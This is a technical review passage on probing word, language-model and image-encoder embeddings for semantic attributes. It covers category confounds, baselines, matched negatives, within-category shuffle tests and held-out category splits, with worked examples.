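The upper bound depends on the method as much as on the norms. The input already contains the answer, so a method that copied it would score about 0.85 for a concept with 13.4 features. Partial least squares reaches only 0.27, partly because it has to express thousands of features through a few components. It also cannot predict features that no training concept has. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, 67% of the McRae features belong to only one concept each, and these features make up about 23% of all concept-feature pairs.

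The score of 0.10 for shuffled features is surprisingly high, since BERT cannot contain information about random assignments. If every feature were equally likely, ten guesses would contain about 0.05 correct features on average and score less than 0.01. The most likely explanation is that some features remained much more common than others after the shuffle, which would let the method ignore the embedding and predict the same ten common features for every concept. Ten features that each belonged to 12% of concepts would be enough for a score of 0.10.

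On this reading, the shuffled norms play the same role as the base rate in F1 selectivity. They show how well a method can score using only how common each feature is, and the remaining 0.15 of the real score depends on the embeddings.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Hamburg group, describes the results more strongly. It says that shuffled features reached nearly the same scores as the real ones and that the mapping is "insensitive to semantic identity". But it reports the same numbers, with no new embeddings or norms. The shuffled features scored 0.10 and the real ones 0.25, which are not nearly the same. The shuffled features come close only to their own upper bound of 0.13.

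### Similarity or properties

Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the mapping recovers which concepts are similar, not which properties they have. Ravens and crows have similar embeddings and similar features, so a method can predict a raven's features from a crow's even if the embedding doesn't represent wings or blackness. In their account, both similarities arise because things of the same kind tend to have much in common. This generalizes the category confound by replacing the labelled supercategory with a concept's near neighbours.

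Their main support is the test with random hypernyms, where making every category label wrong lowered the score only from 0.25 to 0.23. But the score covers all of a concept's features, and hypernyms are a small share of them. If the average concept had one hypernym among its 13.4 features, and the method predicted hypernyms no better than other features, losing every correct hypernym would lower the score by about the same amount.

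The drop is smaller than one might expect, given that embeddings usually encode categories better than other features. If one of the three correct answers for each concept had been a hypernym, losing it would lower the score to about 0.16, unless another correct feature took its place. This can happen because the method always lists ten features. Scoring hypernyms separately before and after the change would show whether the method had been predicting them, but Herasimchyk and colleagues report only the pooled score.

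The change also leaves most of the category's influence intact. A raven labelled as a fruit and a building keeps its other features, many of which it shares with other birds. A method that detected birds and predicted typical bird features would score worse only on the hypernyms. The small drop is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on categories, but it can't be used to estimate that reliance.

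Neighbourhood accuracy is more useful on the Binder ratings than on the McRae norms. On the McRae norms, the real score is about twice the shuffled one for neighbours (0.37 and 0.19) but two and a half times for features (0.25 and 0.10), so measuring similarity does not distinguish the real mapping more clearly. On the Binder ratings, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each rating with the difference in length between the concept's name and the attribute's name. Neighbourhood accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the correlation between predicted and target values hardly changed, from 0.74 to just above 0.7.

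These results show that correlations can be high even for meaningless data, but they don't show that the embeddings fail to represent properties. An embedding can place ravens near crows and also represent that both are black. The category and attribute accounts differ over properties that distinguish close neighbours, and a score pooled over all features does not isolate those cases.

The method also favours broad similarities. It has only 25 components for all the features, so it has to concentrate on contrasts that affect many features at once, such as the one between animals and tools. A separate logistic regression for each attribute doesn't have this restriction and could use a direction that matters only for one attribute, such as taste.

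The choice of embeddings also limits the conclusion. Herasimchyk and colleagues expect their results to extend to other embeddings because the limits come mainly from the norms and the methods. That is reasonable for the upper bound, which involves no embeddings, but less convincing as a claim about what language models represent, since layer 0 holds only static vectors. When Oneata and colleagues tested Gemma, its selectivity was far higher with vectors from later layers and full sentences than with vectors from its input layer.

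Probing on McRae×THINGS also avoids some of these problems, because the dataset leaves out the rarest attributes and each remaining one is scored separately. The numbers from property inference therefore do not apply to these probes, but a probe may still rely on similar concepts.

### A baseline built from the confound

A baseline can test for a particular confound if it contains the confound and leaves out what the probe is supposed to detect. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires such a baseline, in addition to random labels, for probes that check whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. These probes are meant to separate the suspect questions from others the model has presumably never seen. If the two sets differ in topic or style, a probe can separate them without detecting any trace of memorisation.

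Braun therefore trains a second classifier on a declared list of *nuisance* features, which describe the text and not what the model has memorised:

- the average of the item's token embeddings, before the model has processed them
- the frequencies of short sequences of characters
- simple counts, such as length and the share of punctuation
- the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text

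On WikiMIA, which compares Wikipedia texts from before and after a cut-off date, this classifier reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. On matched samples from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52. Random labels should give about 0.5 in both cases, so that baseline could not have shown that only the WikiMIA comparison was confounded. Braun refuses to draw any conclusion about memorisation from WikiMIA, whatever the probe's result.

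Subtracting the second classifier's accuracy from the probe's can overstate memorisation. Braun simulated data with no memorisation and tested whether the probe's advantage was significant at the 5% level. With 96 nuisance features, the same as the number of probe dimensions, the test wrongly found memorisation 3% of the time. With 400 features the rate was 53%, and with 1,200 it was 99%. The extra features made the second classifier harder to fit, so its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, which inflated the probe's advantage.

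To avoid this, Braun compared the probe's accuracy between layers of the model, which cancels the nuisance score. That comparison needed its own correction because differences in style are easier to detect at some layers than at others. The estimated correction varied more than the random results Braun tested it against. Allowing for this uncertainty raised the only nominally significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

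For attribute probes, the nuisance variable is category membership. A researcher could describe each concept by 53 numbers, one per THINGSplus category, each 1 if the concept belongs to the category and 0 if not. A logistic regression trained on these numbers, with the same training and test concepts as the probe, would show how well categories alone predict the attribute. Unlike the category rule, the regression could combine categories.

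The simulations suggest the opposite bias here. A classifier with 53 inputs is easier to fit than a probe with 1,024, so subtracting the classifier's score from the probe's would tend to understate what the probe adds. For taste, an "is food" probe trained on the same embeddings would be a fairer comparison.

The 53 categories also don't cover the 406 concepts that Stoinski and colleagues left uncategorized, so the classifier would give the same answer for all of them. Beating a baseline rules out only the features that the researcher put into it, as Braun acknowledges about the nuisance list. Here, those features would not include narrower groups such as berries.

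## Drawing negative examples from the same category

A probe for "flies" trained with seagulls as positives and tables as negatives can succeed by detecting birds. If the negatives include penguins, detecting birds is no longer enough, because seagulls and penguins are both birds. Drawing negatives from the same category as the positives is the most direct remedy for the category confound, since only the choice of examples has to change. This method requires enough concepts in the category that lack the attribute, correct labels for them, and no narrower category that separates them from the positives.

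### How matched examples change the probe

In the two-coordinate example, with plum at (3, 1) as the only positive and chair at (−3, −1) as the only negative, the maximum-margin weights were (3, 1). Now add mint toothpaste at (−3, 1) as a positive and raw flour at (3, −1) as a negative. For weights $(u, v)$ and a constant of 0, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example is

$$\frac{v - 3|u|}{\sqrt{u^2 + v^2}}$$

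Any weight $u$ on the category makes the numerator smaller and the denominator larger, so the margin is widest at $u = 0$. The weights are then (0, 1), and the probe uses only taste.

A difference-of-means probe needs more than a few such examples. If foods make up a share $p$ of the positives and a share $q$ of the negatives, its weight vector is

$$w = (6(p - q),\ 2)$$

The category's weight disappears only when the category makes up the same share of the positive and negative examples, as it does among the four examples here. If 95% of the things that taste good are foods, a researcher would have to draw 95% of the negatives from foods too.

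In practice, maximum-margin probes also need many matched negatives, because spare dimensions let them classify raw flour as a negative by detecting that it is a powder. That feature doesn't help with vinegar or raw liver. The more varied the bad-tasting foods are, the fewer features other than taste can separate all of them from the positives.

### An early test on word vectors

Sommerauer and Fokkens set out this approach in 2018 after noticing that their logically derived negatives came from only a few categories. To find negatives closer to the positive examples, they averaged the vectors of an attribute's positive examples and collected the words nearest that average. They also collected the neighbours of a few seed words, which for "has wheels" were car, sledge and ship. Crowd workers judged whether the attribute applied to each word, answering "yes", "mostly", "possibly" or "no". The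 researchers counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, set the "possibly" cases aside, and checked disagreements by hand.

They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on word2vec vectors, leaving out one word at a time for testing. Their baseline uses only overall similarity, labelling the words nearest to the average positive vector as having the attribute. They reported its best result across neighbourhood sizes from 100 to 1,000 words. They argued that a classifier that beats this baseline uses information more specific than general similarity.

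On the original CSLB labels, the Spearman rank correlation between each attribute's F1 score and the average cosine similarity of its positive examples was 0.72 for the baseline, 0.52 for logistic regression and 0.59 for the neural network. The classifiers therefore depended less on this similarity than the baseline did, but they still did much better when the positives were alike. Logistic regression scored 0.95 on "makes music", which applies mostly to instruments, and 0.17 on "is heavy", which applies to many kinds of things.

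The next table shows results on the cleaned data. The "full" sets include the logically derived negatives, while the "crowd" sets contain only crowd-judged words and are better balanced across categories. The scores in the column for always answering "yes" can be calculated from the numbers of positives and negatives.

| Attribute | Set | Positives | Negatives | F1, always "yes" | F1, neighbours | F1, logistic regression |
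|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made of wood | full | 87 | 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Has wheels | full | 79 | 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Is dangerous | full | 177 | 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Is dangerous | crowd | 131 | 84 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Kills | full | 101 | 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Kills | crowd | 67 | 49 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Found in seas | full | 83 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
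| Found in seas | crowd | 47 | 28 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

A classifier that beats the baseline may still be detecting categories instead of the attribute. Logistic regression beats the baseline by 70 points on "made of wood", which should make it the clearest success by the researchers' own criterion, but they attribute the result to a category bias because so many of the negatives were animals and foods. The baseline can only identify things in one neighbourhood around an average. A linear classifier can also learn "neither an animal nor a food", which covers wooden things scattered all over the embedding space.

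The result for "is dangerous" is more convincing. The score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 on the crowd set, so the easy negatives contributed little. However, the margin over always answering "yes" is only about 10 points, and the neighbour baseline does worse than always answering "yes".

Some answers suggest that the classifiers learned more than a category. They labelled rhinoceros as dangerous but not giraffe or zebra, and they labelled cocaine as dangerous although its vector is far from those of weapons. The neural network correctly rejected "imitation pistol". But Sommerauer and Fokkens picked these examples to illustrate their hypotheses and did not report how often the classifiers separated such close cases.

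They also tested words that name both an animal and a food, such as chicken, rabbit and turkey. They trained an animal classifier and a food classifier on words with only one of these meanings, then tested both on sets that included the ambiguous words. Each test set had 37 positives and 20 negatives, so always answering "yes" would score 0.79. The animal classifier scored 0.88 (0.52 for the neighbour baseline), and the food classifier scored only 0.36 (0.00 for the baseline).

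Each classifier recognised only words whose dominant meaning was the one it was trained to detect, although the researchers had expected the classifiers to find both meanings in a word's vector. A classifier that learned "is food" from ordinary foods therefore failed on edible things whose vectors lie among those of animals. A probe for an attribute such as "tastes good" could fail on the same words for the same reason.

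### A dataset designed around close negatives

*Towards interpretable, data-derived distributional meaning representations for reasoning* (Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen, 2019) describes a plan for a larger dataset in which general similarity would not separate positive from negative examples. *Why is penguin more similar to polar bear than to sea gull?* (Sommerauer, 2020) explains the plan using seagulls and penguins, and acknowledges that such a dataset cannot remove every correlation.

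Sommerauer's doctoral thesis, *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning* (2022), presents the finished dataset and its results. The dataset covers 21 attributes. Most of them, such as colours, temperatures and "rolls", apply across several categories. For "flies", Sommerauer took candidates from birds, insects and vehicles, since each group contains things that fly and things that do not. Other candidates came from the 200 words nearest to the average vector of the positive examples. Crowd workers then judged the pairs of words and attributes.

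Sommerauer replaced Hewitt and Liang's random labels with a control that preserves similarity. The procedure starts from a random word, adds its nearest neighbour, then adds that word's nearest neighbour, and continues until the chain is as long as the real list of positives. The words in a chain resemble each other but need not share the attribute. Logistic regression still learned to recognise them. Its F1, averaged over positives and negatives and weighted by their numbers, was 0.76 to 0.82 depending on the word vectors, compared with 0.53 for always choosing the larger class. Similarity alone can therefore produce scores that would look like success on a real attribute.

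Seven attributes beat this control on all three sets of word vectors that Sommerauer tested: "flies", "lays eggs", "is juicy", "is square", "has wheels", "has wings" and "used in cooking". Nine did not beat it on any set: black, blue, green, red, hot, warm, cold, round and "rolls". The control may be too strict, because on average 70% of the words in a chain had the same real label, so the control partly reproduced the real task. But Sommerauer also warns that "lays eggs" and "used in cooking" are particularly prone to accidental correlations.

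In a further test, Sommerauer found the training word most similar to each test word and checked whether the two had the same label. A probe that detects the attribute should do about equally well whether or not the labels match. A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training word would get every word right when the labels match and every word wrong when they differ. The table shows results for vectors trained on Wikipedia, summed over all the attributes.

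| Attribute | Correct when the nearest training word has the opposite label | Correct when it has the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 5 of 12 | 33 of 36 |
| Is dangerous | 7 of 14 | 27 of 28 |
| Has wheels | 3 of 6 | 30 of 32 |
| Is red | 16 of 29 | 28 of 31 |
| Is sweet | 4 of 14 | 37 of 47 |
| Used in cooking | 14 of 16 | 40 of 46 |
| All 21 attributes | 132 of 267 (49%) | 641 of 716 (90%) |

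The probe for "flies" correctly labelled puffin as flying, although the nearest training word was penguin. But it wrongly labelled duck, whose nearest training word was rabbit, as flightless.

Small datasets do not explain the gap. Sommerauer built comparison sets of similar sizes from words for people, and the probe had to recognise those marked as female, such as "nun" and "actress". Word vectors are known to encode gender clearly. When the nearest training word had the opposite label, probes on the Wikipedia vectors were right for 174 of 216 test words, or 81%. The sets share many words, so this total is approximate, but it is far above 49%.

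Sommerauer concludes that the attribute probes seem to have learned fine-grained categories instead of isolated attributes. Vague labels probably cause some of their errors. The dataset labels deer and wolves as able to swim but not lions and llamas, so even a perfect swimming detector would be marked wrong on some of these animals. Such inconsistencies affect results most among similar words, which are the words this test uses. The conclusion also applies only to word vectors that ignore context.

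### Matched negatives in sentences

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) used matched negatives to test language models without training a probe. They point out that a probe cannot distinguish attributes that apply to exactly the same things, such as being an animal and being able to breathe. Test sentences avoid this problem because they name the attribute. They compared the probability a model gives to "can fly" after "a robin" and after "a penguin", and counted the model as correct if it was higher after "a robin".

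Choosing negative examples that are similar to the positives requires nearly complete labels. In the CSLB norms, people listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so the most similar concept not labeled with that feature would usually be another animal that breathes. Misra and colleagues used a version of the norms with the gaps filled by hand, covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

They paired each positive concept with four negatives:

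- the closest concept in the WordNet hierarchy
- the concept that shares the most listed properties
- the concept with the most similar GloVe vector
- a random concept

For a zebra's stripes, these were horse, deer, giraffe and bat. The full set contains 49,280 sentence pairs.

The 22 models did well against random negatives, but accuracy fell by as much as 25 percentage points against similar ones. The highest accuracy on any kind of similar negative was 76%, by GPT-J (6 billion parameters), only slightly better than the weakest model's 71% on random negatives. GPT-J preferred the right concept over all four negatives in 53% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. It therefore had some knowledge beyond broad categories, but broad categories were enough to get many of the random pairs right.

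Naming the attribute does not rule out other shortcuts, because a model may just associate "robin" with "fly". To test for this, the researchers used invented words. They told the models that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, then checked whether the models assigned a higher probability to the conclusion "can fly" for the wug than for the dax. Average accuracy was 68.9% without the sentence about the dax, but about chance (47.2%) when that sentence came directly before the conclusion. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (2024) reports that examples in the prompt can help models make such inferences, but inconsistently.

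Later models show the same sensitivity to similar negatives. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated the pairs to cover 17 languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model scored high only when the negatives were random, such as a wren in place of a toaster. Scores dropped markedly when the negative was something similar, such as a coffee maker or a refrigerator. The drop appeared with prompting, sentence probabilities and logistic regression probes trained on the model's internal vectors.

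An earlier paper, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024), trained probes on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes distinguished true from false COMPS sentences less accurately than grammatical from ungrammatical ones. That difference shows that the attribute task is harder, but it doesn't measure how much the probes rely on categories. All these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores may not reflect how current models perform.

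### Scoring and shuffling within a category

A researcher can also use matched negatives to check an existing probe without building a new dataset. *Within-category scoring* compares the probe's scores only among concepts in the same supercategory. A probe that detects only the category gives all of these concepts about the same score, so its scores don't separate the concepts that have the attribute from those that don't.

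A convenient measure is the share of pairs that the probe orders correctly. Each pair consists of a concept with the attribute and a concept without it, both from the same category, and the probe is right if the former scores higher. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 however common the attribute is, and the measure does not depend on the probe's cut-off for answering "yes". (Over a whole test set, the same quantity is known as the area under the ROC curve.)

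Suppose a probe for "is dangerous" gives these invented scores to 17 test concepts:

| Category | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | tiger 2.1, crocodile 1.8, wasp 0.3 | cow 0.5, zebra −0.2, duck −1.0, rabbit −1.4 |
| Tools | chainsaw 0.4, axe 0.1 | spanner −0.6, ruler −1.1, paintbrush −1.5 |
| Weapons | five weapons, all above 2.5 | none |

The animals form 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, and the probe orders 11 of them correctly, reversing only wasp and cow. It orders all 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of tools correctly. The weapons form no pairs because all of them are dangerous. The within-category score is 17/18, or 0.94.

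To find out whether this could be luck, the researcher shuffles the labels *within* each category, so that three animals, two tools and five weapons are still labelled dangerous. There are 35 ways to choose the animals, 10 to choose the tools and one to choose the weapons, which makes 350 labellings. Only three score at least 17/18: one with every pair in the right order, one with a single pair of animals in the wrong order, and one with a single pair of tools in the wrong order. The p-value is therefore 3/350, or about 0.009.

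If a weapon detector replaces the probe, giving 1 to every weapon and 0 to everything else, it scores 0.75 over all 70 pairs in the test set. When the researcher shuffles the labels freely across the 17 concepts, all five weapons are labelled dangerous in 792 of 19,448 cases, so the p-value is 0.04. This could be mistaken for evidence that the detector has learned something about danger. Within categories, however, every pair is a tie, so the detector scores 0.5 under every shuffle and its p-value is 1.

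Real datasets have too many possible labellings to test them all, so a researcher would draw several thousand shuffles at random. Concepts in several categories can be grouped with others in exactly the same categories. With cross-validation, both members of a pair should come from the same test set, because each test set has its own probe and different probes' scores are not on the same scale. A study of 278 attributes should also correct for multiple tests, because about 14 would pass by chance at the 5% level.

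Shuffling the training labels within categories measures how well a newly trained probe can do when the labels contain only category information. Suppose again that 335 concepts taste good, including 287 of the 295 foods. After the shuffle, 287 randomly chosen foods still count as positive, so the new probe can reach an F1 of about 0.91 by detecting food. Category membership cannot explain the amount by which the original probe's F1 exceeds that figure.

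The closest published equivalent for attribute probes appears to be Sommerauer's test of words whose nearest training word has the opposite label. It uses the embeddings to find these words, so it needs no category labels and can show when a probe relies on groups that no list of categories includes. However, the test words differ between sets of embeddings, which makes models harder to compare.

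### When matched negatives run out

When almost every member of a category has an attribute, there are few matched negatives. If 287 of 295 foods taste good, only eight can serve as negatives. Even after combining all the test sets, a within-category score would have to exceed roughly 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.58 if there were 45 bad-tasting foods. For "has a beak", almost no birds are negatives, and any that appear in the data may be labelling errors.

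High purity causes a shortage of positive examples from outside the category. All grass-eaters are animals, so "eats grass" has plenty of matched negatives but no positives that aren't animals. A researcher can test whether the probe separates cows from cats, but not whether it would recognise a grass-eater that was not an animal. "Tastes good" is especially difficult because it is short of both kinds of example.

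Sommerauer's dataset shows that even a deliberate search may find few negatives. It has 20 negatives for "round", 22 for "square" and 24 for "cold", before removing words that the embedding models lack. With 40% of the words set aside for testing, each test set contains fewer than ten negatives.

Even among the matched examples, a probe can detect a narrower category instead of the attribute. Suppose again that 30 of 150 animals eat grass, and that 27 of the grass-eaters and 8 of the other animals are hoofed mammals. A probe that detected only hoofed mammals would have a within-category score of 0.92 among animals, which would be highly significant in a shuffle test. Scoring it among only the 35 hoofed mammals would reduce its score to 0.5, but would leave only eight negatives. Each narrower category rules out another category the probe might be detecting, but leaves fewer examples.

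Even a seagull and a penguin differ in more than flight. Penguins swim underwater and live mostly in cold southern regions, and text about them reflects this. If most of the flightless birds in a dataset were penguins, a probe could succeed by detecting penguins. Including ostriches, emus and kiwis would make that harder, since they have little in common with penguins apart from being flightless birds.

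## Holding out whole categories at test time

A *held-out category split* puts each supercategory entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For example, a researcher might train a probe for "has four legs" on a dataset with no furniture, then test it on chairs and beanbags. A probe that learned only to detect mammals should output "no" for both, while one that detects four legs should output "yes" for the chairs and "no" for the beanbags.

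Holding out a category tests whether what a probe learned carries over to other kinds of things, while matched negatives test whether it can tell members of one category apart. Holding out a category can also expose a probe that detects a combination of categories. For example, a probe could do well on a random split by detecting mammals and certain furniture separately, but it can't learn to detect that furniture if the training set contains none.

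Researchers have tested attribute classifiers on unseen classes since at least 2009, when Christoph Lampert and colleagues used them to recognise new kinds of animal from lists of the animals' attributes. Fircă and colleagues point out that the datasets for such work often contain only animals or only birds, so a classifier can succeed because the new classes resemble the old ones. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) holds out single objects in its colour tests, which leaves other members of the same supercategory in the training set. McRae×THINGS covers enough kinds of object for a stricter test, which Fircă and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025.

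### Five ways to divide the concepts

They trained probes on four image encoders. SigLIP and CLIP learned from captioned pictures, and Swin-V2 and DINOv3 from images alone. For each attribute, they aimed to put 80% of the concepts in the training set and to keep the share of positives similar on both sides, though for some attributes they let the division drift as far as 50–50. They compared five splits:

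- The *random* split ignores similarity, like the standard procedure.
- For the *LLM-based* split, they gave ChatGPT-4o the concept names and asked for pairs of similar concepts, such as cup and mug. Both members of each pair went into the training set.
- For the *similarity* split, they measured how close each concept's embedding was to its nearest neighbour and put the concepts with the closest neighbours in the training set.
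- For the *clustering* split, they divided the embeddings into 100 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and assigned each cluster whole to one side.
- For the *supercategory* split, they did the same with the 53 categories of THINGSplus.

The LLM-based and similarity splits leave most of the category confound in place. ChatGPT-4o's groups were mostly pairs and triplets and covered only 12% of the concepts, and the similarity method left about 60% ungrouped. Both methods also assign the concepts with close relatives to the training set. The test set then contains relatively isolated concepts, but even an unusual food in the test set shares its category with many foods in the training set.

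THINGSplus has 295 foods, but the clusters contain only 18 or 19 concepts on average, so one cluster of foods can be in the training set while another is in the test set. Only the supercategory split is meant to prevent this.

### How far the scores fall

The table gives the F1 selectivity scores that Fircă and colleagues report, averaged over 211 attributes. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from those scores.

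| Encoder | Random | LLM-based | Similarity | Clustering | Supercategory | Loss, random to supercategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 45.0 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 39.9 | 32.1 | 12.9 (29%) |
| CLIP | 43.6 | 42.0 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 33.2 | 10.4 (24%) |
| Swin-V2 | 43.2 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 25.1 | 18.1 (42%) |
| DINOv3 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 12.9 (32%) |
| Average | 43.0 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 29.4 | 13.6 (32%) |

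Holding out supercategories lowers the average score by about a third, and holding out clusters lowers it by about a seventh. The LLM-based split lowers it by only 3%.

The random split also hides differences between encoders. Swin-V2 scores almost as high as CLIP on the random split, but 8.1 points lower when the test categories are new. The average gap between the two encoders trained with captions and the two trained without them grows from 2.7 points to 6.6. Oneata and colleagues had found that image-only encoders did about as well as language models on random splits. Part of that success may depend on having similar objects in the training set. However, this comparison can't establish that captions cause the gap between encoders, because it covers only four, which also differ in architecture and number of training images.

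The correlation between selectivity and supercategory purity falls too:

| Split | SigLIP | CLIP | Swin-V2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| LLM-based | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Similarity | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Clustering | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Supercategory | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.03 |

Fircă and colleagues summarise this as a fall in the mean correlation from 0.37 to 0.12 with clustering and 0.06 with supercategories. The last figure matches the mean absolute value of the four correlations, whose signed mean is −0.015. Both are close to zero, given that a correlation over 211 attributes has a margin of error of about 0.14.

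They read a near-zero correlation as a sign that the probes depend little on supercategories, but the correlation would be about zero whether every probe detected only a category or every probe detected its attribute perfectly. In the first case, every probe would fail on new categories, so pure and impure attributes would score equally badly. In the second, all would score well. The low correlation shows that detecting a category no longer helps a probe do well on the test, but we need to look at the scores themselves to tell whether the probes still detect categories.

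### What the remaining score shows

A probe that had learned only "mammal" would detect none of the four-legged furniture. Its F1 would be 0, and subtracting the score for guessing would make its selectivity slightly negative. The four encoders average between 25 and 33, so their probes must transfer something from the training categories to the new ones.

A probe that succeeds on a held-out category may not be detecting the attribute. Suppose the training set contains kitchen appliances, the test set contains office equipment, and the attribute is "uses electricity". The probe could succeed by detecting manufactured devices, a group that includes both categories. Holding out a category rules out shortcuts that don't extend to it, but not broader ones like this.

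The category labels also make it hard to keep the training and test sets apart. Many THINGSplus concepts belong to several categories, and others belong to none. If no category may appear in both sets, any two categories that share a concept have to go in the same set. If each concept instead counts under a single category, cows could be in the training set as farm animals while dogs are in the test set as mammals. A probe that detects mammals could then get part of the remaining score. Fircă and colleagues do not explain which rule they followed or where they put the uncategorised concepts.

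The paper reports averages and a scatter plot of attributes, so a reader cannot look up how well the probe for four legs did on chairs. It also gives one score per encoder and split, with no range over other ways of assigning the categories. The results could depend on which categories are held out, such as furniture or birds. The splits are public, so other researchers could check both points.

### Why a score can fall

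Reliance on categories is only one possible reason for the loss, because holding out a category changes the training set as well as the test set. For example, an embedding's first coordinate might be 3 for mammals and −3 for everything else, and its second 1 for four-legged things and −1 for the rest. If the probe is trained on dog, at (3, 1), as a positive and spoon, at (−3, −1), as a negative, the maximum-margin weights are (3, 1), as they were for plum and chair. Chair, at (−3, 1), then scores −8, and the probe wrongly outputs "no".

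Adding a table, also at (−3, 1), to the training set as a positive changes the weights to (0, 1), and the probe then classifies chairs correctly. The embedding is the same in both cases, but removing furniture took away the examples that kept the probe from using "mammal". The drop from 43.0 to 29.4 can therefore overstate how much the probes in the random split rely on categories, since those probes had more varied positives to learn from.

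Holding out whole categories can reduce the number of training examples as well as their variety. An attribute whose concepts split 50–50 between training and test has 927 training concepts instead of 1,483. Fircă and colleagues do not report a random split with the same number of training concepts and positives, which would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the smaller training set alone.

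#### Scores that shift as a whole

A probe can also find the right direction and still use the wrong cut-off. Furniture differs from the training concepts in many ways that have nothing to do with legs, and these differences can push all its scores up or down together. Here are invented scores for six pieces of furniture from a probe trained without any:

| Four legs | Score | Not four legs | Score |
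|---|---|---|---|
| Table | −0.9 | Hammock | −1.4 |
| Chair | −1.2 | Mattress | −2.4 |
| Bench | −1.6 | Beanbag | −2.8 |

All the scores are negative, so the probe labels none of the six items four-legged and its F1 is 0. Yet it scores the four-legged item higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. A mammal detector that gave every piece of furniture the same score would get half the pairs right, since ties usually count as half. Reporting the share of correctly ordered pairs within each held-out category would show this difference between the probes, which F1 misses.

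#### Attributes encoded differently in each category

A dog's legs and a chair's legs look different and do different things. An encoder might represent both clearly but along separate directions, so a probe trained on dogs would find only the direction for dog legs.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out how much this matters for a difference-of-means probe. Let $u_1$ be the average embedding of four-legged mammals minus that of other mammals, and $u_2$ the same difference for furniture. If the probe learns from mammals, its error rate on furniture is approximately

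$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert u_2 \rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the probe's scores within each furniture group, $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity of $u_1$ and $u_2$, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal probability used earlier. Suppose $\lVert u_2 \rVert / 2\sigma$ is 2. If the two directions coincide, the probe makes 2% errors. With a similarity of 0.5 it makes 16%, and with 0.2 it makes 34%. If the directions are unrelated, it can only guess.

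The formula centres the furniture scores first, so it doesn't count errors caused by a wrong cut-off. Neuroscientists run the same kind of test on brain recordings and call the result cross-condition generalization performance. Yang and colleagues also found that probes on DINOv3 and on Google's Gemma 4 transferred better after they removed nonlinear steps from the computation. Some of the loss may therefore depend on where in the network a researcher takes the embedding.

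#### Held-out categories that contain less information

Photographs may show a dog's legs more clearly than a sofa's. A probe that detects legs well would then do worse on furniture because the legs are harder to see.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example in which the best possible score is known. Small networks combined the results of simulated studies, and a probe predicted the precision of the combined evidence from their internal vectors. When the simulated data changed, the probe's $R^2$, the share of the variance it accounted for, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best $R^2$ possible from the full input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the drop alone doesn't show that the networks failed. The best $R^2$ possible from the simple part of the input rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's score was 78% of the way from this lower limit to the upper one before the change and 82% after it.

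Nobody knows how well an attribute probe could do at best, but training and testing one on furniture alone gives a rough idea. If that probe also does badly, the embeddings have little usable information about furniture legs, and training on mammals could not have helped.

#### Telling the explanations apart

A few more tests on the same embeddings would help narrow down the explanation. Dolphins, bats and kangaroos are matched negatives for a probe trained on four-legged mammals. If the probe can't separate them from dogs and horses, it has probably learned "mammal". If it can, and a probe trained on furniture also works, the remaining question is whether either probe transfers to the other category. If neither does, even for ordering pairs, the encoder more likely represents animal legs and furniture legs differently.

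*DiRGeo* (2026), which studies how image representations change as a scene gains objects, separates the effect of leaving out a category from the general effect of a smaller training set. It divides the 80 object categories of the COCO photo collection into 40 seen and 40 unseen, in five different ways. It then compares a model trained on all categories with one trained only on the seen ones, to test whether the second model falls further behind on the unseen categories than on the seen ones.

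The same comparison would work for attributes. In an invented example, a probe trained with furniture has an F1 of 0.80 on new mammals and 0.75 on new furniture, while a probe trained without furniture has 0.78 on mammals and 0.30 on furniture. F1 drops by 0.45 on furniture, but the drop of 0.02 on mammals suggests that a small part of this would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.43. That 0.43 combines the effect of category reliance with the effects of shifted scores and different encodings.

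### Attributes that cannot be split

This test can't be run on attributes found in only one supercategory, where it would be most useful. If every grass-eater is an animal, splitting by supercategory puts all the positive examples in either the training set or the test set. Fircă and colleagues dropped 66 of their 277 attributes because they could not divide them as required. Dropping these attributes may also have lowered the correlation with purity on their random splits.

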